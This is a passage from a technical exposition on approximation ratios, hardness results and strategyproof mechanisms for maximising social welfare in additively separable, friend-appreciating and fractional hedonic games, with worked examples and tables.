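For large n, this gives a ratio of about 4 ln n for the best split into two sides. Allowing any number of coalitions doubles the ratio to about 8 ln n, and when V is at least 0, the same ratio holds for social welfare. This proves the theorem by Bullinger and colleagues. The logarithm is unavoidable in this argument because if T were constant, the error could be a constant times n·B.

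The formula gives no guarantee below about 160 agents, because 8/n is then larger than 1/(4 ln n), but a slightly larger T fixes this. Choosing the best T for each n in Wirth's bound gives these ratios for social welfare:

| Agents | Matching | Charikar–Wirth, if V ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 100 | 100 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 75 |

The constants in the proof are not optimized, so the algorithm will usually do much better than the guarantee. With fewer than about 50 agents, the matching has the better guarantee.

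### What V ≥ 0 means in practice

The condition requires the average value to be nonnegative. If all values are 1 or −1, at least half of them must be 1. The condition is much stricter in enemy-averse games, because each enemy cancels n friends. With 100 agents, at most 98 of the 9,900 values can be negative.

When V is well above 0, we hardly need the algorithm, because the grand coalition is already a good approximation. Let P be the sum of the positive pair values and D the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The grand coalition has a welfare of V = 2(P − D), and no partition has more than 2P, so the grand coalition is a P/(P − D)-approximation. If D is 90 per cent of P, it is a 10-approximation. For 1,000 agents, the logarithmic guarantee of 65 is better than P/(P − D) only when D is more than about 98.5 per cent of P.

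Some real data fall in this narrow range. For example, an analyst who subtracts the average from all similarity scores before clustering gets V = 0. A planner shouldn't shift the values just to satisfy the condition, though, because adding the same positive number to every value favours larger coalitions and can change which partition is best. A value of zero should mean that two people are indifferent to sharing a group.

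If V is only slightly negative, the algorithm may still be useful. The coin-toss argument does not depend on the sign of V, so an algorithm that finds the best split within a factor of c still has an expected CW of at least SW(π*)/(2c). Its expected social welfare is |V|/2 lower than its expected CW. If |V| is at most SW(π*)/(2c), the expected social welfare is therefore at least SW(π*)/(4c), and the ratio only doubles, from 2c to 4c.

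Adding two dummy agents who value each other highly can raise a very negative V to zero, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee for the real agents. If V = −100 and the best partition has a welfare of 6, two dummies who value each other at 50 raise V to 0 and the optimum to 106. An algorithm can then pair the dummies and leave everyone else alone, which achieves a ratio of 1.06 without creating any welfare among the real agents. The same thing can happen with real agents when one group's high values offset negative values elsewhere, which is another reason to split the game into connected pieces and compute V for each.

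Solving the semidefinite program takes most of the time. Wirth gives a method whose running time is the number of pairs with non-zero value times n, up to logarithmic factors. It makes sense to compare the split with the grand coalition and a maximum-weight matching, keep the best of the three, and then try to divide each coalition further. In the game with ten couples, the matching is already optimal, and repeatedly dividing the two sides of five couples would give the same partition.

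### Can the ratio be improved?

No polynomial-time algorithm is likely to achieve a constant ratio for the two-sided problem. Arora, Berger and colleagues ruled out a ratio of (log n)^γ for some unspecified γ > 0 in *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs*, and the survey *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011) cites a later proof for every γ below 1/6. Both results assume that some problems in NP cannot be solved in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning time 2^((log n)^k) for a constant k. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but still widely held.

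These results concern splits into two sides, with no condition on V. A short reduction carries them over to social welfare in games with V = 0 by giving every agent i a twin i′. Agents i and j value each other at w(i,j), as do their twins i′ and j′. Agents i and j′ value each other at −w(i,j), as do i′ and j. Each agent and its twin value each other at 0. The four values for each i and j cancel, so V = 0 and SW equals CW in every partition.

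- If the original agents have a split with a CW of m, we can put every twin on the side opposite its agent. Each of the four values then contributes w(i,j)·x_i·x_j, so the new game has a partition with a welfare of 4m.
- Conversely, take any partition of the new game with welfare S. Sending its coalitions to two sides by coin tosses gives a split with a CW of at least S/2. Let y_i be 1 if i is on the left and i′ on the right, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they are together. The CW of this split is 4 times the sum of w(i,j)·y_i·y_j, so that sum is at least S/8. Moving each 0 to 1 or −1 in turn, without lowering the sum, gives a split of the original agents with a CW of at least S/8.

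If the best split is worth m, a c-approximation for the new game has S ≥ 4m/c, which yields a split worth at least m/(2c). So a c-approximation for social welfare would give a 2c-approximation for the two-sided problem. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (log n)^γ with γ below 1/6 for all games with V ≥ 0.

This bound is far below log n. Even for a million agents, (ln n)^(1/6) is only about 1.55. *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* described the gap as open in 2011.

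A better ratio would need a different relaxation or a different kind of proof. Alon and colleagues show that R can exceed the best two-sided CW by a factor that grows like log n, so no rounding of the vectors can always stay within a smaller factor of R. They also obtain better ratios for sparse networks. If we can colour the agents with k colours so that no two agents with a non-zero value between them share a colour, the ratio is O(log k), which is constant for planar networks. If every agent has at most Δ non-zero values, Δ + 1 colours are enough, so the ratio is O(log Δ). A matching guarantees a ratio of Δ + 1 for such networks without requiring V ≥ 0.

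### Why counting agreements does not help

Correlation clustering has far better guarantees than log n for maximising agreements. With weighted pairs, agreements are the summed absolute values of the pairs a partition agrees with, instead of a count, and *disagreements* are the summed absolute values of all other pairs. Correlation welfare (CW) is agreements minus disagreements. In the running example, the best partition disagrees only with the pair c and d, which has value 6. Its agreements total 23, so its CW is 23 − 6 = 17.

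Wirth's thesis contains a polynomial-time algorithm that always achieves at least 0.7664 of the maximum agreements, a ratio of about 1.305. The maximum can be approximated more closely if every pair is simply similar or dissimilar. For that case, according to *Correlation Clustering with a Fixed Number of Clusters*, Bansal, Blum and Chawla gave an approximation scheme, which can get within any fixed percentage of the maximum in polynomial time.

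These results do not carry over to welfare because separating everyone can achieve many agreements without any welfare, as in the five-agent game with only signs. Requiring V ≥ 0 doesn't prevent this. For example, in a game with 1,024 agents, the value between two agents can be the entry in the corresponding row and column of the Hadamard matrix from the previous section. All values are then 1 or −1, and V = 1,024. Leaving everyone alone achieves 261,632 agreements, one for each dissimilar pair. Because the values nearly cancel inside any large coalition, no partition has a welfare above 32,768, so no partition has more than 261,632 + 16,384 agreements. A partition without any welfare is therefore within 6 per cent of the maximum number of agreements. In larger games of this kind the percentage shrinks towards zero, so even an approximation scheme for agreements does not guarantee any welfare.

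Wirth describes the same effect in MaxCut. The best-known approximation algorithm guarantees about 0.878 of the largest cut. If the largest cut contains 52 per cent of the total weight, the algorithm guarantees less than 46 per cent of the total, whereas dividing the nodes at random cuts 50 per cent on average.

A guarantee for agreements does say something about welfare when D is not too large. For the 0.7664 algorithm, the earlier formula, agreements = SW/2 + D, gives

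SW(π) ≥ 0.766 · SW(π*) − 0.467 · D.

In the running example, D is 13, so the algorithm would return a partition with a welfare of at least 9.2, almost half of the optimum.

Minimising disagreements is another option when a game has few conflicts. Disagreements equal P − SW/2, and for games in which all values are 1 or −1, Wirth presents an algorithm that has at most four times the minimum. If the best partition has a pair value of 0.9P, it has 0.1P in disagreements. The algorithm then has at most 0.4P in disagreements and a pair value of at least 0.6P, which is a 1.5-approximation for welfare whatever the sign of V. But if the best partition has a pair value of only 0.75P, four times its disagreements is P, so the guaranteed welfare is 0.

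## When friends outweigh enemies: a constant guarantee

In a friend-appreciating game, where a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −1/n, welfare depends mostly on how many friendships are inside coalitions. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a quarter of the optimal welfare, whatever the sign of V.

### The welfare of a coalition

Friendship may be one-sided, so we count a link from i to j whenever i regards j as a friend. A mutual friendship counts as two links. A coalition of k agents contains k(k − 1) ordered pairs. If g of them are links, the others contribute −1/n each, and

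SW = g − (k(k − 1) − g)/n = g(1 + 1/n) − k(k − 1)/n.

Let f be the number of links in the game. No partition has welfare above f, because each link contributes at most 1.

If we keep only the signs in the running example, it has five mutual friendships, so f = 10. The grand coalition's welfare is 10 × 1.2 − 20/5 = 8. The partition {a,b,c},{d,e} loses the friendship between c and d, which lowers welfare by 2.4, but it also reduces the number of ordered pairs from 20 to 8, which raises welfare by 2.4. Both partitions therefore have a welfare of 8, and no other partition does better.

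The grand coalition can also be far from optimal. Take a star of ten agents in which nine leaves each regard the centre as a friend and there are no other friendships. A coalition of the centre and m leaves has a welfare of m × 1.1 − m(m + 1)/10 = m(10 − m)/10:

| Leaves with the centre | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SW** | 0.9 | 2.1 | **2.5** | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Putting everyone in one coalition gives a total welfare of 0.9, while grouping the centre with five leaves gives 2.5. Each further leaf adds one friendship, but also a penalty in both directions with every leaf already in the coalition. In a star of n agents, the highest total welfare is about n/4, while the grand coalition's welfare is always below 1.

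### Keeping connected groups together

Flammini and colleagues studied these games in their 2020 paper on strategyproof mechanisms. The simplest mechanism ignores what the agents report and always forms the grand coalition, so nobody can gain by lying. But if the game has fewer than n − 1 links, the grand coalition has negative welfare, which is worse than putting each agent in its own coalition.

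A better mechanism connects two agents if at least one of them regards the other as a friend, and makes each connected group a coalition. A connected group of k agents has at least k − 1 links, so we can replace k − 1 in the welfare formula by g:

SW ≥ g(1 + 1/n) − kg/n = g(1 − (k − 1)/n).

Since k is at most n, this is at least g/n. Adding up all the groups gives a welfare of at least f/n, so the mechanism is an n-approximation.

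Flammini and colleagues give the star as an example where the ratio is n, but the formula gives only about n/4. A long line comes closer to n. Suppose 100 agents stand in a line and each regards only the next one as a friend. They form one connected group with a welfare of 0.99. Splitting the line into ten groups of ten breaks nine friendship links but raises welfare to 81.9.

Such bad cases occur only when agents have few friends on average. The connected groups always have welfare of at least f(1 + 1/n) − (n − 1), so if agents have two or more friends on average, the mechanism is a 2-approximation. With an average of three or more, the approximation ratio is below 1.5.

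### Splitting at random first

Flammini and colleagues avoid very large groups in sparse games by tossing a fair coin for each agent to send it to the left or the right. The connected groups on each side become the coalitions. A short calculation proves that the expected welfare is at least a quarter of the optimum.

1. A link survives if both its agents land on the same side, which happens with probability 1/2.
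2. If a link survives, its side contains these two agents and on average half of the other n − 2, which makes n/2 + 1 agents.
3. By the inequality for connected groups, each surviving link contributes at least 1 − (k − 1)/n, where k is the size of its group. The group is no larger than its side, so the contribution is at least 1 − (n/2)/n = 1/2 on average.

Each of the f links therefore contributes at least 1/4 on average, and the optimum is at most f, so the ratio is at most 4. The published proof instead uses three cases, based on the number of links. It adds that for large n the ratio is close to 4 or better with high probability, not just on average.

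In the star with ten agents, the random split has an expected welfare of 9/4 = 2.25, close to the optimum of 2.5. In the running example with signs only, its expected welfare is 4.6, while the connected groups achieve the optimum of 8. If the reports are reliable, it makes sense to compute both partitions and keep the one with higher welfare.

A planner who trusts the reports can also avoid randomization. The lower bound in the proof depends only on the number of agents and links on each side, so we can easily compute its expected value after placing some of the agents. We can therefore place the agents one by one, each time choosing a side that keeps this expected value at f/4 or more. This gives a deterministic 4-approximation.

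All these ratios still hold if agents can be indifferent to some others. Replacing a penalty with 0 can only raise a coalition's welfare, and the optimum is still at most f.

### Why agents have no reason to lie

The random split is strategyproof because the coin tosses do not depend on the reports. Fixing the coin tosses and everyone else's reports, the other agents on agent i's side form groups through their own links, and i's report cannot break these groups up. If i reports truthfully, its coalition includes all its friends on that side.

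- If i conceals a friend, either the coalition stays the same or i loses at least that friend. A lost friend costs 1, which is more than i can save by avoiding enemies.
- If i falsely names an enemy as a friend, it can only gain more enemies, since it already has every friend it could get.

The argument works for any division of the agents made before they report, including no division at all, so the mechanism that keeps connected groups together is also strategyproof. But tossing the coins repeatedly and keeping the best split would break strategyproofness, because the choice of split would then depend on the reports. The deterministic 4-approximation is not strategyproof for the same reason.

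An older strategyproof mechanism by Dimitrov and Sung puts two agents together only if chains of friendship lead from each to the other. Its partitions are core stable, but it leaves everyone in the star alone, so it has no finite ratio.

Flammini and colleagues use two games that differ in one agent's reports to show that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can have a ratio below 2. The star with ten agents shows why. A mechanism with a ratio below 2 cannot put all nine leaves with the centre, since its ratio would then be at least 2.5/0.9, or about 2.8. Some leaf x is therefore separated from the centre and has a utility of at most 0. Suppose x claims that everyone is its friend. Under the new reports, the grand coalition has a welfare of 17 × 1.1 − 9 = 9.7, while partitions that separate x from the centre have at most 4.8. To keep its ratio below 2, the mechanism must put x with the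 centre. This gives x a true utility of at least 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, so x gains by lying. The same example shows that a mechanism that always returns an optimal partition is not strategyproof.

For deterministic strategyproof mechanisms, this leaves a wide gap between the lower bound of 2 and the ratio of n from connected groups.

### The optimum and obvious manipulation

Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025) proved in *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences* that finding an optimal partition is NP-hard. Pagano and Schlenga, apparently unaware of the proof, still describe this question as open in a May 2026 paper.

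*3-Partition*, the NP-hard problem of dividing 3m whole numbers into m triples with equal sums, offers one way to see the difficulty. It seems to fit because, under the welfare formula, a given number of links inside coalitions yields higher welfare when the coalitions are equal in size. Equal coalitions contain fewer ordered pairs. For example, two coalitions of ten contain 180, while one of eight and one of twelve contain 188.

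We can use this to build a hard game. Each number becomes a circle of that many mutual friends, and we add m much larger circles of equal size. One member of each small circle regards one member of every large circle as a friend. If the sizes are suitable and there are enough friendless agents to keep the penalty 1/n low, the best partition keeps every circle whole and joins each small circle to exactly one large one. The number of links inside coalitions is then fixed, so welfare is highest when the m coalitions are equally large. This is possible exactly when the numbers can be divided into m groups with equal sums, and in the standard version of 3-Partition only triples can reach the required sum. 3-Partition is NP-hard even when the numbers are small, so the game does not become too large.

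The 2025 paper also gives a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio of 4 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows. In some games the algorithm does nearly this badly. Unlike the coin-free split, it rules out *obvious manipulation*, meaning that no lie can improve either the best or the worst outcome an agent might get across all possible reports by the others. Troyan and Morrill (2020) introduced this notion for agents who do not know what the others will report.

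Even an optimal mechanism can pass this test if it breaks ties in favour of fewer coalitions. In the running example with signs only, it would choose the grand coalition over {a,b,c},{d,e}. No lie can improve agent i's best case, because the others' reports can already lead to a coalition of i and exactly its friends when i is truthful. For the worst case, suppose that i is one of ten agents and has six enemies. These six might all name one another and i as friends, while the remaining three name nobody. The only optimal partition then puts i with its six enemies, whatever i reports. This is the worst possible coalition for i, so no lie can improve the worst case either.

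The test is much weaker than strategyproofness. Leaf x in the star can still gain by lying if it knows the others' reports, and a planner should expect this among colleagues who know each other well.

### How small the penalty is

The results for optimal mechanisms also depend on the exact penalty for an enemy. Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, consider games with values −x, 0 and 1. For 100 agents, their theorem gives these results for penalties up to 1:

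| Penalty x | Is there an optimal mechanism that resists lying? |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.0002 | yes, even a strategyproof one |
| about 0.0002 to 0.0088 | no, every optimal mechanism is obviously manipulable |
| about 0.0099 to 1 | yes, one without obvious manipulation |

The gap between 0.0088 and 0.0099 is still open. When there are no neutral agents, every penalty up to 0.01 gives the same preferences, in which agents prefer coalitions with more friends and break ties in favor of fewer enemies.

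The result in the first row holds because splitting a connected group loses at least one link and removes fewer than n²/2 penalties. If the penalty x is at most about 2/n², the split cannot increase total welfare, so the connected groups are optimal. This optimum is easy to compute, and we already know that the mechanism is strategyproof. The NP-hardness result therefore requires a penalty well above 2/n², such as the usual 1/n.

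### The worst-off agent

Connected groups are also useful when the goal is to maximize the lowest utility of any agent. Each agent is grouped with all its friends, and the enemies in its group lower its utility by less than 1 in total. Elkind and colleagues show that this is a 2-approximation for the lowest utility if everyone has at least two friends. An agent with only one friend may get 2/n when it could have had almost 1, so the ratio can rise to n/2. For mutual friendships, they give another algorithm that keeps the ratio below 2 even when some agents have only one friend. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for this goal too.

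For the geometric mean of the utilities, the best ratio so far is much weaker. Pagano and Schlenga obtain a ratio of 2n when friendships are mutual, using an algorithm that starts from pairs and triangles of friends and then lets some agents move.

### The same friendships with enemies first

The same friendships can produce far less welfare if agents put avoiding enemies first. Suppose 100 agents are split into two groups of 50, and each agent is friends with exactly the 50 agents in the other group. This gives 5,000 links. With friend-appreciating values, the grand coalition has welfare 5,000 × 1.01 − 99 = 4,951. With enemy-averse values, the optimum is 50 pairs with welfare 100, because any larger coalition contains enemies.

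The random split shows that the optimum of a friend-appreciating game always lies between f/4 and f, so counting the links is enough to estimate it within a factor of 4. In an enemy-averse game, the optimum depends on how large the groups of mutual friends are. This is so hard to determine that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio of n^(1−ε) unless P = NP.

Lying is also harder to prevent. Flammini and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that every optimal mechanism for enemy-averse games is obviously manipulable. In the earlier five-agent game, agent 1 regards only agent 2 as an enemy, and the best partition puts everyone together, which gives agent 1 a utility of −2. If agent 1 claims that all the others are its enemies, every optimal partition leaves it alone with a utility of 0, whatever the others report. The lie improves agent 1's worst case, and agent 1 can see this without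 knowing the other reports.

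## Fractional games: why pairing agents gets at least half the optimum

A ratio of 4 was possible in friend-appreciating games because enemies do little harm there. In fractional games, a maximum-weight matching achieves a better ratio of 2, with no restriction on the values.

### When a coalition should grow

Averaging the two values in each pair leaves welfare unchanged in fractional games, so we can again assume symmetric values. Let W be the sum of the pair values inside a coalition of k agents. Each pair value counts once for each of its two agents, and every utility is divided by k, so

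SW = 2W/k.

The welfare of a coalition of two is the value of the pair, so the welfare of a matching is the sum of its pair values.

Suppose an agent who is alone joins the coalition, and its values for the members add up to s. Welfare becomes 2(W + s)/(k + 1), which is higher than before exactly when s exceeds W/k, half of the coalition's current welfare. In the running example, the coalition of c and d has W/k = 3. Agent b's values for them add up to only 2 − 1 = 1, so b should stay out.

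By a similar calculation, two coalitions with k₁ and k₂ agents should merge only if the pair values between them add up to more than W₁·k₂/k₁ + W₂·k₁/k₂. If the coalitions are the same size, the ties between them must be worth more in total than the ties inside them. The two triangles of friends from the first section have three ties between them and six inside, so they should stay apart.

When all values are 0 or 1, a coalition of k mutual friends has welfare k − 1, the most that any coalition of k agents can have. A partition into groups of mutual friends therefore has welfare n minus the number of groups. Graph theorists study the same problem under the name *dense graph partition*. They define a group's density as its number of links divided by its number of nodes, which is half its welfare.

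An optimal partition can contain coalitions whose members are not all friends. For example, a game might have four bakers and six millers, where every baker is friends with every miller but agents in the same trade are indifferent to each other. *Dense Graph Partitioning on sparse and dense graphs* (Bazgan, Casel and Cazals, 2021) proves that the grand coalition is optimal in such games. Here its welfare is 2 × 24/10 = 4.8. Splitting the agents into two coalitions, each with two bakers and three millers, also gives 4.8, but total welfare is lower if any coalition has a different ratio of bakers to millers.

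### Why finding the optimum is NP-hard

Aziz and colleagues proved in 2015 that maximising welfare is NP-hard even with symmetric values of 0 and 1. Their proof reduces from Partition into Triangles, which remains NP-hard even when the nodes are split into three sets X, Y and Z with no links inside any set. Each node becomes an agent, and linked agents value each other at 1.

If the network splits into triangles, every agent can get 2/3, for a total of 2n/3. The proof shows that no coalition has a higher average utility. Suppose a coalition contains x agents from X, y from Y and z from Z. It has at most xy + yz + xz links, so its average utility is at most

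2(xy + yz + xz)/(x + y + z)².

This is at most 2/3 if (x + y + z)² ≥ 3(xy + yz + xz). Multiplying out the square and moving everything to one side gives

x² + y² + z² − xy − yz − xz ≥ 0,

which is always true, because the left side is half of (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)².

The average reaches 2/3 only if x = y = z and all possible links between the three sets are present. Such a coalition can be split into x triangles. For example, in a coalition with two agents from each set, each agent has four friends and gets 4/6, the same as in a triangle. A welfare of 2n/3 is therefore possible exactly when the network can be split into triangles. The argument depends on the three sets because they rule out groups of four mutual friends, who would get 3/4 each.

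The same reduction proves that it is hard to maximize the utility of the worst-off agent or the geometric mean of the utilities. For the worst-off agent, Aziz and colleagues also give a 3-approximation algorithm when values are 0 or 1. The algorithm starts from a largest matching and spreads the unmatched agents over the pairs as evenly as possible.

Bazgan and colleagues later showed that when all values are 0 or 1, the problem is NP-hard even if every agent has exactly three friends. It is also NP-hard if every agent has exactly three non-friends, but solvable in polynomial time if no agent has more than two non-friends.

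### Comparing a coalition with a random matching

The league schedule from the additive case gives a short proof that a maximum-weight matching is a 2-approximation. For any coalition of k agents in an optimal partition, we choose one round of its league at random.

- *If k is even*, there are k − 1 rounds, and each pair meets in one of them. The expected value of the round is W/(k − 1), which is more than half of the coalition's welfare of 2W/k.
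- *If k is odd*, there are k rounds, and the expected value is W/k, exactly half of the coalition's welfare.

At least one round has at least the average welfare, so each coalition in an optimal partition contains a matching with at least half of that coalition's welfare. Together, these matchings form a matching among all the agents, and a maximum-weight matching has at least as much welfare.

Bullinger and colleagues give this argument in *The Power of Matching for Online Fractional Hedonic Games*. As in the additive case, it also holds when some pair values are negative.

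A triangle of agents who value each other at 1 shows that the guarantee of half the optimum cannot be improved. In one coalition, the three agents have a total welfare of 2 × 3/3 = 2, while a matching leaves at least one of them alone and has a welfare of at most 1. A game made of many separate triangles has the same ratio, so the guarantee cannot be improved for large games either.

In the running example, the matching {a,b},{c,d},{e} has welfare 9, which is optimal. If c and d valued each other at 4 instead of 6, its welfare would be 7, and {a,b,c},{d,e} would be slightly better at 22/3.

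A planner can start from the matching and look for improvements. In a game of triangles, letting each unmatched agent join the pair it belongs with produces the optimum. But this search does not improve the guarantee. In one example, there are two groups of ten agents. Agents in the same group value each other at 1, and each agent has one partner in the other group, with partners valuing each other at 1.01. All other values are 0. The maximum-weight matching consists of the ten cross-group pairs and has a welfare of 10.1, while the two groups have a total welfare of 18. Merging two cross-group pairs would lower their joint welfare from 2.02 to 2.01, and moving a single agent would lower it further, so the search stops immediately. As the groups get larger, the ratio approaches 2.

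### From 4 to 2, and whether 2 can be improved

Aziz and colleagues had proved the ratio of 2 for symmetric values of 0 and 1, but only 4 for general symmetric values. To prove 4, they take an optimal coalition of k agents and repeatedly pick the most valuable pair among the remaining agents. Every pair with positive value then shares an agent with a picked pair worth at least as much, and each picked pair shares an agent with fewer than 2k pairs. The coalition's welfare is 2W/k, where W is the total value of its pairs, so it is less than four times the total value of the picked pairs.

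In *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games*, Flammini, Monaco and Zhang (2017) kept the existing maximum-weight matching algorithm but lowered its proven approximation ratio to 2. They did this by bounding the ties among matched agents separately from the ties between matched and unmatched agents.

No ratio better than 2 seems to be known for all fractional games, and Bullinger and colleagues still called it the best known in 2025. *Open Problems in (Hyper)Graph Decomposition* (2023) asks whether it can be improved even when all values are 0 or 1, and whether an approximation scheme exists. An improvement would need coalitions of three or more, since no matching does better than half the optimum on a triangle.

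For some games with values of 0 and 1, better ratios are available:

- *Exactly three friends each.* Bazgan and colleagues give a 4/3-approximation.
- *Many friends.* The welfare of the grand coalition is the average number of friends. If everyone has at least δ friends, it is an (n − 1)/δ-approximation, because no partition has more than n − 1. With 100 agents who have at least 80 friends each, the ratio is below 1.24.
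- *Few non-friends.* If the number of non-friends per agent is bounded by a constant, Bazgan and colleagues can get within any fixed percentage of the optimum in polynomial time.

Flammini, Kodric and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, knew of no hardness result beyond the NP-hardness of finding the exact optimum. The triangle proof does not supply one. If all but a handful of 3,000 agents split into triangles, the maximum welfare is only slightly below 2,000, so an algorithm with a ratio of 1.01 may not distinguish this case from a complete split. Ruling out ratios close to 1 would require showing that it is hard to tell networks that split completely into triangles from networks where a fixed share of the nodes is always left over. Results of this kind exist for related packing problems, so an approximation scheme for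 all games is unlikely. A hardness result for ratios close to 1 would still leave open which ratios between there and 2 can be achieved in polynomial time.

### When agents report their own values

When all values are 0 or 1, a planner can use the matching even if agents might lie. Flammini and colleagues show that the matching is strategyproof if the planner breaks ties in a fixed order. An agent gets 1/2 if it is paired with a friend and 0 otherwise, so only an agent that gets 0 would have a reason to lie.

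Suppose a lie changes the matching and pairs such an agent with a friend. The lie cannot lower the reported value of the old matching, because the agent contributed nothing to it. It cannot raise the value of the new matching either, because the agent's true contribution there is already as high as possible. Since the old matching was at least as good as the new one under the true report, and the new one is at least as good under the false report, the two must be tied under both reports. But then the fixed order would have chosen the same matching both times.

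With other non-negative values, preventing lies means losing much more welfare. The mechanism that always forms the grand coalition achieves welfare V/n. Every coalition with positive welfare contains at least two agents, so no partition has welfare above V/2, and the ratio is n/2.

No deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a ratio below n/2. The proof uses an even number n of agents in a circle, where each values only the next one, alternately at a small α and a far smaller β. Pairing the agents along the α links gives a welfare of nα/4, while the grand coalition gives only (α + β)/2. If a mechanism separates an agent from the next one, that agent gets 0. It could then gain by lying that it values the next agent at 1, which is so large that any mechanism with a ratio below n/2 must put the two together. A strategyproof mechanism with such a ratio would therefore have to form the grand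 coalition, whose ratio is close to n/2.

| Possible values | Ratio of a known strategyproof mechanism | No mechanism is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 6/5 |
| non-negative | n/2 | n/2 |
| −1, 0 and 1 | O(n), or 8 with random choices | 2, or 3/2 with random choices |
| any | none | no finite ratio |

The lower bounds in the first two rows are for deterministic mechanisms. All of these bounds apply to mechanisms that never produce negative welfare, or negative expected welfare if they make random choices.

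### Exact solutions on tree-like networks

Dynamic programming over subsets solves small fractional games. The shape of the network can help with larger ones, but less than it does in additively separable games.

The running example with agents along a street shows why. In that version, a–d, a–e and b–e have value 0. After placing a and b, the additive method needed only one number for the case in which c and d are together. It was 7, the best total before adding the value of c–d itself. In the fractional game, we don't know what a pair value contributes until we know the final size of its coalition. We therefore have to keep several possibilities:

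| With c and d | Size | Sum so far | Welfare of finished coalitions | Final welfare with e alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (a and b form a pair) | 2 | 0 | 3 | **9** |
| a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14/3 |
| a and b | 4 | 7 | 0 | 13/2 |

The additive method would keep only the last row and miss the fractional optimum in the first.

*Maximizing Utilitarian and Egalitarian Welfare of Fractional Hedonic Games on Tree-like Graphs* extends this table to any tree decomposition. For each way of splitting a bag, the table records the size k and the sum of pair values W of every unfinished coalition. When a coalition's last agent leaves the bag, the algorithm adds 2W/k to the welfare of the finished coalitions. If the values are integers between −M and M, the sums lie between −n²M and n²M, and the running time is (nM)^O(tw), where tw is the treewidth.

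For a fixed treewidth, this running time is *pseudopolynomial*, meaning polynomial in the values themselves but not in their number of digits. When all values are 0 or 1, M is 1 and the time is n^O(tw), which is polynomial for a fixed treewidth. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with a small vertex cover, even when the values are large, but leaves open whether one exists for games with large values and bounded treewidth.

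Hanaka, Ikeyama and Ono also give a much faster algorithm for *block graphs* with values of 0 and 1. These are networks made of groups of mutual friends in which two groups share at most one agent and the groups never link up into a ring. For example, two triangles that share one agent form a block graph. Keeping all five agents together gives a welfare of 12/5, but splitting them into a triangle and a pair gives 2 + 1 = 3.

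In every block graph, some optimal partition consists only of stars and groups of mutual friends. The proof repeatedly splits coalitions and shows that welfare does not fall. Each split either separates a group of mutual friends at the edge of a coalition from the agent it shares with the rest, or cuts a single link between two larger parts. With so few kinds of coalition to consider, the algorithm needs only about n·Δ⁴ steps, where Δ is the largest number of friends any agent has. Trees are a special case in which the only coalitions of more than one agent are pairs and stars.

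### Dividing by the number of companions

The *modified fractional game* divides by k − 1 instead of k, so an agent's utility is the average value it assigns to its companions. A coalition's welfare is 2W/(k − 1), so a pair's welfare is twice its pair value. *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, 2020) proves that some optimal partition has no coalition of more than three agents.

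The published proof splits off one well-chosen pair at a time, but a simple argument using random division also works. If we randomly divide a coalition of four or more agents into pairs, with one group of three if the number is odd, every agent still has at least one companion. Its companions are chosen at random from its old ones, so its expected average value for them is unchanged. The expected welfare is therefore also unchanged, so at least one such division has at least as much welfare as the original coalition.

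Groups of three are sometimes necessary. Three mutual friends have a welfare of 3 together but only 2 if one of them is left out. This example is also the worst case for a maximum-weight matching. If the pair values in a triple add up to W, the triple has welfare W. Its best pair has value at least W/3, and therefore welfare at least 2W/3. A maximum-weight matching is therefore a 3/2-approximation in every modified fractional game.

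Bullinger's algorithm forms the groups with the highest pair values first. It guarantees only half the maximum welfare, but it always returns a Pareto optimal partition. For example, if four agents in a row have values of 1, 1.01 and 1 between neighbours and 0 between all other pairs, the algorithm pairs the middle two for a welfare of 2.02, while a maximum-weight matching pairs the first two and the last two for a welfare of 4.

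With symmetric values of 0 and 1, the optimum can be computed exactly. Every agent in a pair or triangle of friends gets 1, the highest possible utility, so covering as many agents as possible with disjoint pairs and triangles maximizes welfare. An algorithm by Hell and Kirkpatrick finds such a cover in polynomial time. The problem is easier than Partition into Triangles because a pair gives its members the same utility as a triangle.

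Bullinger left open whether the optimum can also be found in polynomial time for other values. It can, by using *simplex matching*, a generalisation of matching that Anshelevich and Karagiozova solved in polynomial time. Simplex matching divides agents into pairs and triples at the lowest total cost, provided that the three pairs inside any triple together cost at most twice as much as the triple. This condition always holds if we set each cost to minus the welfare, because for a triple with welfare W, the three pairs cost −2W together and the triple costs −W. Agents who are better off alone can be paired with dummy agents of value 0.

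This rule is easier to optimise but much less useful for finding communities, because it gives no reason to form large groups. In the game with two triangles, the two triangles have a total modified welfare of 6, and so do three pairs that each take one agent from each triangle. Under the usual fractional rule, the triangles have a total welfare of 4 and the pairs have 3.

### Why the factor is 2 here and n for sums

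The matching is the same under all three utility rules, because for pairs the rules differ only by a constant factor. What changes is how much a larger coalition is worth. If k agents all value each other at 1, the welfare of their coalition exceeds that of the best matching by these factors:

| Agents in the coalition | Sums | Fractional | Modified fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
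| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5/4 |
| 10 | 9 | 9/5 | 1 |
| 101 | 101 | 2 | 1.01 |

A matching keeps only about one in k of the ties in a coalition of k agents. If utilities are sums, each remaining tie counts the same as before, so welfare falls by a factor of about k. Under the fractional rule, each remaining tie is divided by 2 instead of k, so it counts k/2 times as much. Welfare then falls by a factor of at most 2.

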